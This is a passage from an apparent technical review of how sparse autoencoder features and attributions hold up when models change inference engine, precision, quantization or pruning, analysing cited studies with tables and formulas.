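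*TOPLOC* may also make latent swaps look too rare, because it ranks single coordinates, and the largest are the most reliable. At the 2,048th generated token, 99.5 percent of the top 128 entries had the same exponent in both computations, compared with 91.5 percent of all 4,096. A latent's score is a sum over all the coordinates, so even a small score can include errors from large coordinates.

The largest difference between routers and dictionaries is probably that a router's choice affects later layers. If two engines choose different experts, the layer's outputs differ more, and so do the inputs to later routers. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes how this amplifies the gap between the engines' final outputs. A dictionary can't have this effect if it only reads activations, but it can if its reconstruction replaces them.

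If the model itself is a mixture of experts, however, its routers can send the same token to different experts in different engines, which changes the activations the dictionary receives. By the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 94 percent of tokens have passed through at least one different expert. Estimates based on rounding noise in dense models, such as the one below, could therefore be much too low for mixture-of-experts models.

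### An estimated range

The rate formulas need ρ, the number of latents per unit of score near the cutoff, and σ, the typical error in a score. If the change in the activation points in a random direction,

σ ≈ r · q · R

where r is the length of the change relative to the activation, q is the root mean square of the activation's coordinates, and R is the length of an encoder row.

Khatri's measurements provide r. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Huang and colleagues provide ρ, which is about 11 for k = 32, 31 for k = 64 and 78 for k = 128. R = 1 and q = 3 are assumptions. The value of q is a guess based on the reconstruction error of 1.35 that Huang and colleagues report for their widest dictionary at k = 32. If that error is an average over coordinates, q = 3 makes it 15 percent of the mean squared activation, which is plausible for a dictionary of this size.

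The table gives the expected number of latents replaced per token, followed by the share of the active set.

| Change in the activation | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% (fp16) | 0.03 (0.09%) | 0.08 (0.12%) | 0.20 (0.15%) |
| 0.5% (bf16, low) | 0.09 (0.29%) | 0.26 (0.41%) | 0.47 (0.36%) |
| 1.3% (bf16, high) | 0.24 (0.76%) | 0.48 (0.75%) | 1.21 (0.95%) |

With Gemma's fp32 noise, the same calculation gives about one swap per 110,000 tokens for k = 32 and about one per 16,000 for k = 128.

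The number of swaps is proportional to each of ρ, r, q and R, apart from a small correction where the two rate formulas meet. For example, if q is really 6, all the numbers roughly double. Raising k from 32 to 128 increases the swaps per token five- to sevenfold, depending on the noise, but the share of active latents replaced changes by less than a factor of two. A dictionary with a larger k can therefore have swaps on many more tokens while losing a similar share of its active latents.

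The assumption of a random direction is doubtful. Khatri found that the noise was largest in the directions where the activations vary most (rank correlation 0.88), and encoder rows probably favour those directions too. If the noise and the rows were confined to the same 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, σ would be 2.8 times as large. But if the errors of latents near the cutoff had a correlation of 0.9, the swap rate would fall to about a third of its value.

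Applying these two factors to the bf16 rows gives a swap rate of roughly 0.1 to 3 percent of the active set. The corresponding share of tokens with at least one swap ranges from about 3 percent to nearly all. Swaps should replace a smaller share of the activation mass than of the active set, because the swapped latents have small values.

This range is for a dense model in bf16. It combines noise from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters with score densities from GPT-2 small, which has about 0.1 billion. The noise figures are medians for a change of batch size in one software stack, and two engines with different kernels could differ more. The router and nearest-neighbour figures both fall within the range, but they measure other selections, so they support it only weakly. If a fifth of the active set changed in a comparison on a dense model, a wrong tensor or a missing normalization step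 would be a more likely explanation than rounding.

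## Frozen dictionaries on quantized models

Quantizing a model can disturb its activations much more than changing the engine does. Two studies applied frozen dictionaries to quantized models. Their results seem to conflict, but both can be true because one study measured the activity of individual latents and the other measured reconstruction. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Evan Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 4 bits and found that only 12 percent of a dictionary's active latents still followed their original pattern of activity. The LessWrong post *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* reports that dictionaries for two Gemma 3 models reconstructed the activations of 4-bit copies almost as well as those of the originals.

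### Correlations under weight rounding

Duan used two public residual-stream dictionaries, one with 32,768 latents for layer 4 of Pythia-70M and one from Gemma Scope with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To simulate quantization to b bits, Duan gave each output channel of a weight matrix the scale

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

and replaced every weight w in the channel with s · round(w/s). The results went back into floating-point tensors, so the arithmetic stayed the same and only the weights changed. Embeddings, biases, normalization layers and the dictionary kept their full precision.

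Both versions of each model then processed the same WikiText-2 tokens, 200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. If x_t is a latent's value on token t in the original model and y_t is its value in the quantized one, the latent's score for stability is the Pearson correlation

c = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_t − x̄)² · Σ(y_t − ȳ)²)

Duan counts a latent as surviving if c is above 0.9 and as damaged if c is below 0.5. The percentages in the table are shares of the latents that were active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens in the original model (5,688 for Pythia and 7,144 for Gemma).

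| Weights | Pythia survived | Pythia damaged | Gemma survived | Gemma damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INT8 | 98.3% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | 0% | 81.3% | 0% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

As a null test, Duan compared the unquantized Pythia with itself. Every latent had a correlation of 1, so the measuring code adds no drift. The test kept the engine and hardware fixed, so it doesn't measure how far the correlations would fall if only the kernels changed.

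The survival rate depends heavily on the cutoff. For Pythia at INT6, it is 80 percent with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44 percent with a cutoff of 0.95. Gemma's median correlation at INT6 is 0.903, so a cutoff of 0.9 splits its latents roughly in half, even though none has a correlation below 0.5.

Depth made an even larger difference. When Duan repeated the Pythia experiment at layer 2, 99.95 percent of latents survived INT6 and 94.7 percent survived INT5, compared with 62.4 and 38.0 percent at layer 4. Layer 4 comes after only two more blocks of rounded weights, so accumulated weight error alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. The two layers also have different dictionaries, and nobody has separated the effect of the dictionary from the effect of depth.

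### What a correlation leaves out

These percentages are not swap rates, because a correlation gives most weight to a latent's largest values, while swaps mostly affect its smallest. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of 50,000 tokens, with a value of 10 on ten of them and 1 on the other ninety. If quantization turns it off on those ninety, it loses 90 percent of its activations, but its correlation is still 0.96, so it survives. A latent with equal values on all 100 tokens would not survive losing 20 of them. The correlation would also stay at 1 if quantization halved a latent's value on every token.

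The correlations may still reflect the jump in the selection rule. According to Duan, the average relative error in the weights roughly doubles with each bit removed, from 1.2 percent at INT8 to 2.4 at INT7 and 4.9 at INT6. If the errors in the scores double too, the squared error of a latent without a jump quadruples, and so does the shortfall 1 − c while it is small. With a jump, doubling the error doubles the number of tokens on which the latent crosses its threshold. Each crossing adds about the same squared error, so the shortfall only doubles.

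For Pythia at layer 2, the median shortfall grew about fourfold with each bit removed, from 0.0004 to 0.0015 to 0.0058. For Gemma, whose dictionary uses JumpReLU, it grew a little less than twofold each time, from 0.029 to 0.050 to 0.097. The jump in JumpReLU should produce this slower growth. But Pythia at layer 4 was in between, with factors of 2.5 and 3.1, and Duan doesn't state which selection rule the Pythia dictionaries use. A constant amount of rounding noise, added whenever the weights change at all, would also make Gemma's growth factors smaller.

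### Why the reconstruction error hardly moved

The LessWrong study tested Gemma 3 4B and 12B, quantized with the bitsandbytes library to 8 bits using LLM.int8() and to 4 bits using NF4. It used the official residual-stream dictionaries for layer 17 of the 4B model and layer 24 of the 12B model. The text came from the Pile dataset, and the results had stabilized by 200,000 tokens.

| Model | FVU, bf16 | FVU, 8-bit | FVU, 4-bit | Rise in cross-entropy at 4 bits |
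| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 | 2.7% |

FVU compares each reconstruction with the quantized model's own activation, so it can stay the same even when quantization changes which latents are active. Consider a TopK dictionary with k = 1 in a plane, where latent A points at 0 degrees and latent B at 11.5 degrees. An activation of length 10 at 5 degrees scores 9.96 on A and 9.94 on B, so the dictionary selects A and the error has a length of 0.87. If quantization rotates the activation to 6.5 degrees, the two scores swap and the dictionary selects B, but the error length is still 0.87, so FVU doesn't change.

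The LessWrong study's own data suggest that quantization did change the codes. In its "noise-floor" test, the ratio of the activations' movement under quantization to the dictionary's error on the original model was between 1.10 and 1.87. If the codes had stayed the same, the reconstructions would have too, and the whole movement would have been added to the error. FVU would then have more than doubled, unless the movement tended to point against the original error, but it rose by at most 9 percent. The study interprets this as the dictionary absorbing a real disturbance. That's fair for the reconstruction, but a dictionary can only absorb a disturbance by changing its latents' values, which latents it selects, or both.

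An FVU of 0.0035 is very low, but it doesn't establish how many latents changed. It may mostly reflect a few directions in which the activations vary enormously. If 99 percent of the variance lay in directions that the dictionary reconstructs perfectly, an overall FVU of 0.0035 would mean that it misses 35 percent of the remaining variance. Quantization might then have moved the activations mainly along the high-variance directions, and one or two large latents could have accounted for nearly all of the change.

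Measurements of a smaller Gemma 3 model support this suspicion. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* that the official dictionary for Gemma 3 1B had an FVU of 0.011 with only 11 latents active per token. Their own TopK dictionaries for the same model, with k = 64, had an FVU of 0.367. The main difference may be that they first rescaled every coordinate of the activation to unit variance, which stops a few large coordinates from dominating. The dictionaries also differ in training, so the comparison isn't proof.

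Unusually long activations at the first token could have a similar effect, but in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the first activation would need to be more than 300 times as long as the others to account for 99 percent of the total squared length. In Gemma-2-2B, chanind-goodfire measured a ratio of 13.7. A few large coordinates on every token therefore seem a more likely cause, unless the ratio is much higher in Gemma 3.

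The clearest evidence against relying on FVU comes from models that no longer work. Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 1B, which means that they set a share of its weights to zero, and applied the official dictionary without retraining. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda instead ranks each weight by

|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the norm of the input that the weight multiplies, taken over a sample of text.

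| Gemma 3 1B | Perplexity | FVU | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| 30% pruned, Wanda | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
| 50% pruned, Wanda | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| 50% pruned, magnitude | Over 1 million | 0.077 | 4.5 |

A perplexity above a million is worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 260,000 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, yet the dictionary still explained 92 percent of the variance in this model's activations. Borobia and colleagues conclude that dictionaries remain usable on models pruned with Wanda up to 50 percent, but for Gemma 3 that conclusion applies to a model that can't predict text. A 4-bit model with an FVU of 0.0038 could likewise have intact features or a lot of damage.

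### Where the two studies actually disagree

The two studies don't conflict at 8 bits. Duan found that about 99 percent of latents survived, and the LessWrong study found an FVU within 0.0003 of the original. They appear to conflict at 4 bits, where they used very different quantizers.

In Duan's scheme, one scale covers a whole output channel, so a single large weight makes the grid coarser for thousands of others. At INT4, the average relative error in the weights was 21 percent. NF4 gives each small block of weights its own scale and places its 16 levels closer together near zero, where most weights are. As a result, it harms prediction less. INT4 raised perplexity by 46 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 371 percent in Pythia-70M. NF4 raised the cross-entropy of the Gemma 3 models by 2.0 and 2.7 percent, or about 6 to 8 percent in perplexity if the original cross-entropy was around 3. The survival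 rate under NF4 is therefore probably much higher than the 12 percent found at INT4.

Depth is a less likely explanation, since both studies use activations from about halfway through Gemma models. But they use different models, dictionaries, text and metrics. Correlation gives every active latent equal weight, however small its contribution, while FVU weights errors by their squared size. FVU might therefore barely change even if NF4 disrupted many weak latents.

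Neither study reports testing a TopK dictionary. The Gemma Scope dictionary uses JumpReLU, and the LessWrong post doesn't specify its dictionaries' activation function. A TopK dictionary could do better or worse, depending on how much of the quantization error is shared by the latents near the cutoff.

### Which latents survive

Duan also tried to predict which latents would survive at INT6 from the original model alone. A logistic regression used four statistics for each latent: how rarely it is active, its mean value, its peak value, and the ratio of peak to mean. It separated survivors from the rest with an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma.

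A latent's peak value was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Gemma, 5 percent of latents in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92 percent in the quarter with the highest. For Pythia, the figures were 13 and 96 percent. This fits the earlier analysis of margins, because a small error can turn off a latent that never rises far above its threshold. But part of the effect comes from using correlation as the measure. If quantization added the same error to every latent, those that vary most would keep the highest correlations, and latents with high peaks usually vary more.

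The regression's coefficients are harder to interpret. Rarity has the largest, 4.5 for Pythia and 17.8 for Gemma, with rarer latents surviving better when the other statistics are held constant. Duan warns against reading the coefficients separately because the predictors are correlated. The problem is worse for three of them, because the logarithm of the peak-to-mean ratio is exactly the logarithm of the peak minus the logarithm of the mean. The data can't determine separate coefficients for these three, so the regression's penalty on large coefficients determines them.

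The same latents tend to fail whether weights are rounded or removed. Duan pruned both models by magnitude until their perplexity was close to that at INT6, then compared the two groups of latents that fell below 0.9. The overlap, as a share of all latents in either group, was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. It would have been about 0.24 and 0.37 if failures under the two methods were independent. For Gemma, 48.7 percent of latents failed under rounding and 61.4 percent under pruning, which limits the overlap to 0.793. The measured overlap is close to that limit, so almost every Gemma latent that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

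### Dictionaries on pruned models

If pruning and quantization endanger the same latents, studies of pruned models offer some guidance about quantized ones. But they don't provide the missing evidence on frozen TopK dictionaries. Borobia and colleagues trained new TopK dictionaries, with k = 64, for each pruned model. For their tests with frozen dictionaries, they used the official Gemma dictionaries instead.

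A latent in the original model's TopK dictionary counted as preserved if it and a latent in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's nearest neighbour by decoder direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. At 30 percent sparsity, pruning with Wanda preserved 67 percent of latents in Gemma 3 1B and 79 percent in Gemma 2 2B. Magnitude pruning preserved 52 percent in Gemma 3 1B and 21 percent in Gemma 2 2B.

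These match rates are difficult to interpret, because two dictionaries trained on the same unpruned model with different random seeds matched on fewer than 4 percent of latents. Removing a third of a model's weights is unlikely to change its features less than changing a seed does. Borobia and colleagues treat the low rate between seeds as a noise floor, and argue that the much higher rates between models must reflect real effects of pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models. If the dictionaries for the original and pruned models both started from the same random directions, many latents could match because they moved little during training.

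Shared starting points could also produce the paper's finding that rare latents survive pruning best. With 30 percent magnitude pruning in Gemma 3 1B, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 15 percent of the most frequent fifth. Rarely active latents get few updates during training, so they would stay closer to their initial directions in both dictionaries. This objection doesn't apply to Duan's frozen dictionaries, where latents that were active more often also failed more often. The pattern may well be real, but the retrained dictionaries add little support for it.

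Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving latents matter more to the model's output. They encoded an activation, set one latent to zero, put the decoded result back into the model, and measured the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. In unpruned Gemma 3 1B, it averaged 0.695 for the 100 best-matched latents and 0.696 for the 100 worst-matched. They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance. But these dictionaries leave more than a third of the standardized variance unexplained, so even a reconstruction with every latent intact changes the predictions, and that change could hide the effect of removing one latent. The comparison needed a baseline with the full reconstruction in place and no latent removed.

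A frozen dictionary's performance seems to depend on the method of compression as well as the amount. On Gemma 2 2B, the official dictionary's FVU was 0.267 before pruning. Pruning to 30 percent sparsity raised it to 0.283 with Wanda and 0.369 with magnitude pruning. L0 rose from 89 to 93 with Wanda and fell to 53 with magnitude pruning.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) also covers only pruning and leaves quantization to future work. It removes half of the weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, then compares the original dictionaries with new ones trained on the pruned models. The table gives the explained variance (1 minus FVU) at layer 12 of the pruned Gemma-2-2B.

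| Activations | Original dictionary | Retrained dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.859 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.750 |

Retraining gained very little on the residual stream. The gains were larger for attention and MLP outputs, so results for the residual stream shouldn't be extended to them. The comparison also has no row for the unpruned model, so it can't show how much accuracy the original dictionary lost through pruning.

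Other parts of the comparison are less reliable. Gupte and colleagues report the pruned model's cross-entropy without a dictionary beside each result, so it should be the same in every column. For the MLP output, it is 5.056 in the original dictionary's column and 3.125 in the others, so the columns can't come from the same test. Most of the other losses are multiples of 1/64, the spacing between bf16 values in that range. For the attention output, the gap between one dictionary's "loss score" of 1.000 and another's 0.667 corresponds to a single bf16 step in the loss.

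The frozen dictionary's accuracy also differed between the two pruning studies. Both pruned half of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda and applied a Gemma Scope dictionary to the residual stream at layer 12. Gupte and colleagues found an FVU of 0.133, and Borobia and colleagues found 0.373. The gap could be due to their different text, to dictionaries of different width or sparsity, or to an error in how one group ran the model.

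### Can perplexity miss the damage?

The main support for the claim in the title of Duan's paper comes from Gemma-2-2B. Rounding the model's weights to 7 bits (INT7) lowered perplexity by 5.6 percent, so it would look better than the original by perplexity alone, but 18.7 percent of the active latents fell below a correlation of 0.9.

But the baseline is suspicious. When Duan split the text into blocks of 256 tokens, the unquantized Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 458. Pythia-70M, a model about 30 times smaller, had a perplexity of 68 on the same text in blocks of 512. The larger model should have the lower perplexity, but its perplexity was about seven times as high. The two models tokenize text differently, which makes the comparison inexact, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

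Duan suspected that short blocks were the cause and repeated the test with a 2,048-token sliding window that advanced 512 tokens at a time. After the first window, every scored token had at least 1,536 tokens of context. Perplexity fell to 46, which still looks too high. For comparison, *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) reports perplexities of about 8.5 to 13 on WikiText-2 for most compressed versions of "Gemma 2B", probably the earlier Gemma model of similar size. Gupte and colleagues mostly report a cross-entropy of 3.125 for Gemma-2-2B with half its weights removed, or a perplexity of about 23, though on different text. Duan cautions that the sliding-window figures aren't comparable with published benchmarks and uses them only to check the trend.

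Borobia and colleagues had the same problem. With a 256-token context, their unpruned Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity of 410, which they call anomalously high and partly attribute to the short context. The short context may contribute, but Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7 in the same study, so something specific to Gemma also seems to be involved.

A missing start token is one possible explanation. Gemma's tokenizer normally puts a special token at the beginning of a text, and Gemma models can perform very badly without it. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, saishf asked why the model did so poorly on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The maintainers concluded that the missing token was the most likely cause and patched their code to add it for every Gemma 2 model. In *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*, smart-liu reported the same cause for terrible results with the first-generation Gemma-7B.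 Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* calls adding the token the most important caveat for fine-tuning that generation.

The missing token could also explain why the sliding window helped so much. If a program tokenizes the whole text once and then cuts it into pieces, only the first piece can have a start token. With 256-token blocks, the model has to predict every later block without a start token and with little context. With the sliding window, the scored tokens are far from the beginning of the window, so the missing token may affect them less. Duan scored 288,893 of 288,894 tokens, which is consistent with tokenizing the whole text before cutting it but doesn't establish that this happened. The paper doesn't describe how the start token was handled, and other faults could have raised the perplexity.

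If the baseline model is already failing on its input, a 6 percent improvement in perplexity doesn't show that INT7 would look harmless in normal use, because rounding the weights might offset part of the fault. Duan found improvements of 6.3 to 6.7 percent on each of five random samples, which rules out sampling noise but not a fault common to all five. At INT6, perplexity was 4.0 percent worse in blocks but 3.5 percent better with the sliding window, so even the direction of the change depended on the protocol.

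Gemma's survival rates would need to be measured again too. They would still correctly describe how the latents changed in that experiment, but the dictionary would have received activations unlike those Lieberum and colleagues trained it on. Its latents might be either more or less stable on ordinary input.

The evidence for the claim is weaker in Pythia, but its baseline raises no such concern. At INT7, perplexity rose by 2.3 percent while 13.7 percent of latents fell below 0.9. Many people would accept that rise without suspecting that so many latents had changed noticeably. At INT6, perplexity rose by 14.7 percent, which is a clear warning. So perplexity did track the damage in Pythia, although it showed little of it at INT7.

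Perplexity is also especially insensitive to changes in a model's output, because it uses only the probability of the correct next token, and gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. Duan also compared Gemma's logits before and after rounding. The average absolute change was 0.31 at INT8, 0.58 at INT7 and 1.00 at INT6, growing steadily even when perplexity improved. The paper concludes that behavioural metrics alone are insufficient, but the logit comparison would have shown that INT7 had changed the model, though not which latents were affected.

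### GPTQ, AWQ, fp8 and quantization-aware training

These four studies cover simple rounding and bitsandbytes, which are only some of the quantization methods people deploy. None of them applies a dictionary to a model quantized with GPTQ or AWQ, an fp8 model, or a checkpoint from quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the weights can adapt. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of interpretability tools on quantized models in general as preliminary.

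GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to reduce the effect of rounding on each layer's output, so they should disturb a dictionary less than simple rounding to the same number of bits. The pruning results give some support by analogy, since Wanda also accounts for the inputs and raised the frozen dictionary's error less than magnitude pruning did. Common GPTQ and AWQ settings also use finer scales. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026), a study of how 4-bit weights affect attention heads and task performance, uses a separate scale for each group of 128 weights in its GPTQ and AWQ tests. Duan's experiments use one scale per row, which can cover 2,304 weights or more in Gemma-2-2B.

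Duan's INT7 results allow a rough estimate for fp8 weights. Rounding a number to E4M3 changes it by about 2.2 percent on average, close to the 2.4 percent that Duan reports for INT7. If the effect on latents depends mainly on the size of the weight error, around 80 to 85 percent of them would keep a correlation above 0.9 at the layers where Duan measured INT7. The estimate ignores activation rounding, which many fp8 engines also do, and the Gemma part of it depends on the doubtful baseline.

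The effect of quantization-aware training on a frozen dictionary is harder to predict because the extra training can change the weights beyond rounding them. The resulting model may predict text better than a rounded copy of the original, but its activations may be less like those the dictionary was trained on. Gemma 4 has checkpoints of this kind, which the LessWrong study lists as a subject for further work.

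Existing studies of quantized models' internals can't answer these questions because they measure other quantities. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) compared 4-bit and 8-bit models with their fp16 originals and found that the number of "dead" neurons hardly changed. That number could stay the same even if different neurons were dead, just as L0 can stay the same when different features are active.

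Anyone testing a frozen dictionary on an AWQ-quantized Gemma model should first check that the model works. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026), a common AWQ package produced a Gemma-2-9B that scored a perfect 1.0 on the TruthfulQA benchmark and zero on LAMBADA across four random seeds. The researchers didn't determine whether the software or the model's architecture was responsible. A frozen dictionary would probably give strange results on such a model, and those results wouldn't show how well the dictionary's features survive a working 4-bit quantization.

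## Whether reported feature activations and attributions stay valid

Researchers usually publish statements about codes rather than the whole codes, for example that a latent fired on a certain token or made the model more likely to output a certain word. Switching the inference engine or numeric precision makes some of these statements false and barely affects others.

### How far one swap moves the reconstruction

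A ReLU latent fades out. Its contribution shrinks along with its score, so there is nothing left to lose when it turns off. A TopK latent leaves from the cutoff. If the cutoff is τ, the latent's value drops from about τ to 0 in one step, and another latent's value rises from 0 to about τ. If their decoder vectors d_i and d_j have length 1 and meet at an angle θ, the reconstruction moves by

‖τd_j − τd_i‖ = τ√(2 − 2cos θ)

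For τ = 2, the distance is 2.83 if the vectors are orthogonal and 0.89 if their cosine is 0.9. If n latents swap at once and all the vectors are orthogonal, the distance is τ√(2n), which is 5.66 for four swaps at τ = 2.

This jump can be much larger than the disturbance that caused it. Suppose an activation has length 50 and two implementations disagree by 1 percent, a distance of 0.5. A single orthogonal swap at τ = 2 moves the reconstruction more than five times as far. The new reconstruction may be just as close to the activation, but on the other side of it.

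When a latent drops out under a threshold rule, the reconstruction moves by τ. A TopK swap moves it by more than τ if the cosine between the two latents' decoder directions is below 0.5, and by less if it is above 0.5.

### Which claims depend on the cutoff

The table lists common claims about latents, from the least exposed to swaps to the most exposed.

| Claim | What swaps do to it |
| --- | --- |
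| "This latent represents years" (from its top examples) | Very little, since top examples are usually far above the cutoff |
| "A classifier on these latents detects sentiment" | Each swap shifts the classifier's output by a small part of the total |
| "The latent fires on 0.1 percent of tokens" | Entries and exits partly cancel |
| "The latent's value on this token is 1.5" | The value becomes 0 if the latent drops out, and otherwise changes slightly |
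| "The latent is active on this token" | The claim becomes false if the latent drops out |
| "The latent never fired in this text" | One entry on any token makes it false |

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the passages where its value is highest. An error of 1 percent might reorder those passages, but nearly all of them would stay on the list. This is consistent with the results on quantized models, where a latent's peak value was the best single predictor of whether it survived. But if a latent never rises far above the TopK cutoff, an error could push even its highest values below the cutoff.

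A label can still fit a latent's strongest activations after the transfer but describe its weaker ones poorly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that small activations are often polysemantic, meaning that they occur in several unrelated contexts. TopK removes some of these. Gao and colleagues automatically generated explanations, in the form of token patterns, from up to 16 random nonzero activations per latent. The share of activations these explanations covered was over 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU dictionaries with similar sparsity, and precision was only slightly lower. But these scores count a value just above the cutoff as much as a peak, so swaps affect them more than they affect a label based on top examples.

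For a linear classifier that adds up c_i z_i over many latents, replacing latent i with latent j changes the output by about τ(c_j − c_i). If τ is 0.5, the latent that leaves has a weight of 0.8, and the latent that enters has a weight of 0, the output falls by 0.4. A drop from 3.0 to 2.6 lowers the classifier's confidence from 95 to 93 percent and doesn't change its decision. A classifier that uses only one latent is more vulnerable because no other latents contribute to its output. Gao and colleagues tested single latents as classifiers on 61 tasks, but they fitted the classifiers to the scores before selection, which don't jump at the cutoff.

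Firing frequencies are fairly stable if the errors are random. A latent that fires on 1,000 of a million tokens might lose 30 of them and gain 30 others, which leaves its frequency at 0.1 percent. As long as the selected scores are positive, TopK also makes the frequencies of all latents add up to k on both implementations, so one latent can fire more often only if others fire less. Individual frequencies can still change if the difference between the implementations lowers the same latent's score on every token.

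With BatchTopK, how often latents fire can change even within the reference implementation, when thresholds replace batch selection for inference. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, applied BatchTopK to a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base. This kind of dictionary reads the input to each MLP block and predicts the outputs of that block and all later ones. In training, 360 latents were active per token across the model's 36 layers. For inference, they gave each latent its own threshold, the average of the smallest values that survived selection in the batches where the latent fired. But latents fire in bursts, so a rare latent's threshold comes from the batches in which it was most active and ends up too high. With these thresholds, only 289 latents were active per token, a fifth fewer than in training. Bussmann and colleagues used a single threshold for the whole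 dictionary, which doesn't depend on a rare latent's few activations in this way.

Whether a latent stays active on a given token depends on its margin, the distance between its score and the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is fixed and the error in the latent's score is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. A latent 0.01 above the cutoff then drops out 16 percent of the time, and one 0.03 above it about 0.1 percent of the time. Most claims that a latent is active on a token probably hold between engines, since the earlier estimate for a dense bf16 model was that roughly 0.1 to 3 percent of the active set changes. A latent that stays active keeps nearly the same value, because its value changes only by the error in its score.

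### Absence claims and rare latents

The claim that a latent never fired in a document stays true on the target only if the latent remains below the cutoff on every token. By contrast, one strong activation is enough to preserve the claim that it fired somewhere in the document.

Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents, k = 32, and one swap happens every ten tokens. This replaces about 0.3 percent of the active set, which is within the estimated range. The average latent then newly enters the active set on about 3 tokens per million. If these entries were spread evenly over latents and tokens, a latent that didn't fire on a million tokens on the reference would have only a 5 percent chance of not firing on those tokens on the target. The true chance is probably much higher, since a latent that never fires may never come close to firing. But a claim that a latent never fired doesn't include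 how close it came.

The code doesn't include it either. A reader can at least compare an active latent's value with the smallest active value on the same token, but an inactive latent's value is zero whether its score was −3 or just below the cutoff. In the six-latent example, "years" disappeared from the code although its score hadn't changed, so the zero didn't mean that the model had stopped representing a year.

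Even without numerical differences, the absence of a latent is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each "say during" feature was active on only some.

Results for rare latents are vulnerable to changes in engine or precision for two reasons. In Huang and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, rare latents were often close to the cutoff and dropped out far more often than common latents when the text was paraphrased. Statistics about a rare latent are also erratic because they rest on few activations. If a latent is active on five tokens in a test set and other latents displace it on two of them, 40 percent of the evidence for it is lost.

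In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, though, rarer latents were no more fragile than others after the regression controlled for activation strength, so rarity itself isn't the cause. The two studies use different measures, but together they suggest that a rare latent is fairly safe if its values are high but not if they are near the cutoff.

### How attributions work

An attribution is a number stating how much a latent contributed to another latent or to an output, such as the logit y of the predicted token. To compute attributions with a sparse autoencoder, researchers can write the activation as

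x = W_dec z + b + e

where e is the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Keeping this error term means that the rest of the model receives exactly the activation it would have received anyway. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) treats error terms as part of the circuit, and puts them at 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

The cheapest method multiplies a latent's value by a gradient:

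A_i = z_i · ∂y/∂z_i

This is a first-order estimate of how much y would fall if latent i were set to zero. A common variant, attribution patching, replaces z_i with the difference between the latent's values on two prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such estimates are reliable only for small changes, and recommends using them as a shortlist to check by other methods. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also uses integrated gradients, a slower but more accurate method that averages the gradient over several points between the old value and the new one.

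Ablation measures the effect of a latent on y more directly. A researcher sets z_i to zero, keeps the error term, runs the rest of the model, and records the change in y. This captures nonlinear effects that a gradient misses, but it takes a separate run for each latent.

An attribution graph covers many layers at once. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, a transcoder's predictions stand in for the outputs of the MLP blocks, and each layer gets an error node at each token for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the output logits. An edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

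A_{s→t} = z_s · w_{s→t}

where w_{s→t} is the sum over all linear paths from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder row of t. To make these paths linear, they hold attention patterns and normalization factors at the values they had on the prompt. The score of t is then the sum of its incoming edges.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs of this kind for Gemma-3-4b-it with a separate transcoder for each layer. In that design, the weight of the simplest path is the dot product of the decoder vector of s and the encoder row of t. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that this dot product doesn't depend on the input, so all the variation comes from the value of s. It doesn't depend on the implementation either, because both vectors belong to frozen transcoders. A transfer therefore changes an edge only through z_s, which can jump, and through the attention patterns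 and normalization factors, which should shift only slightly.

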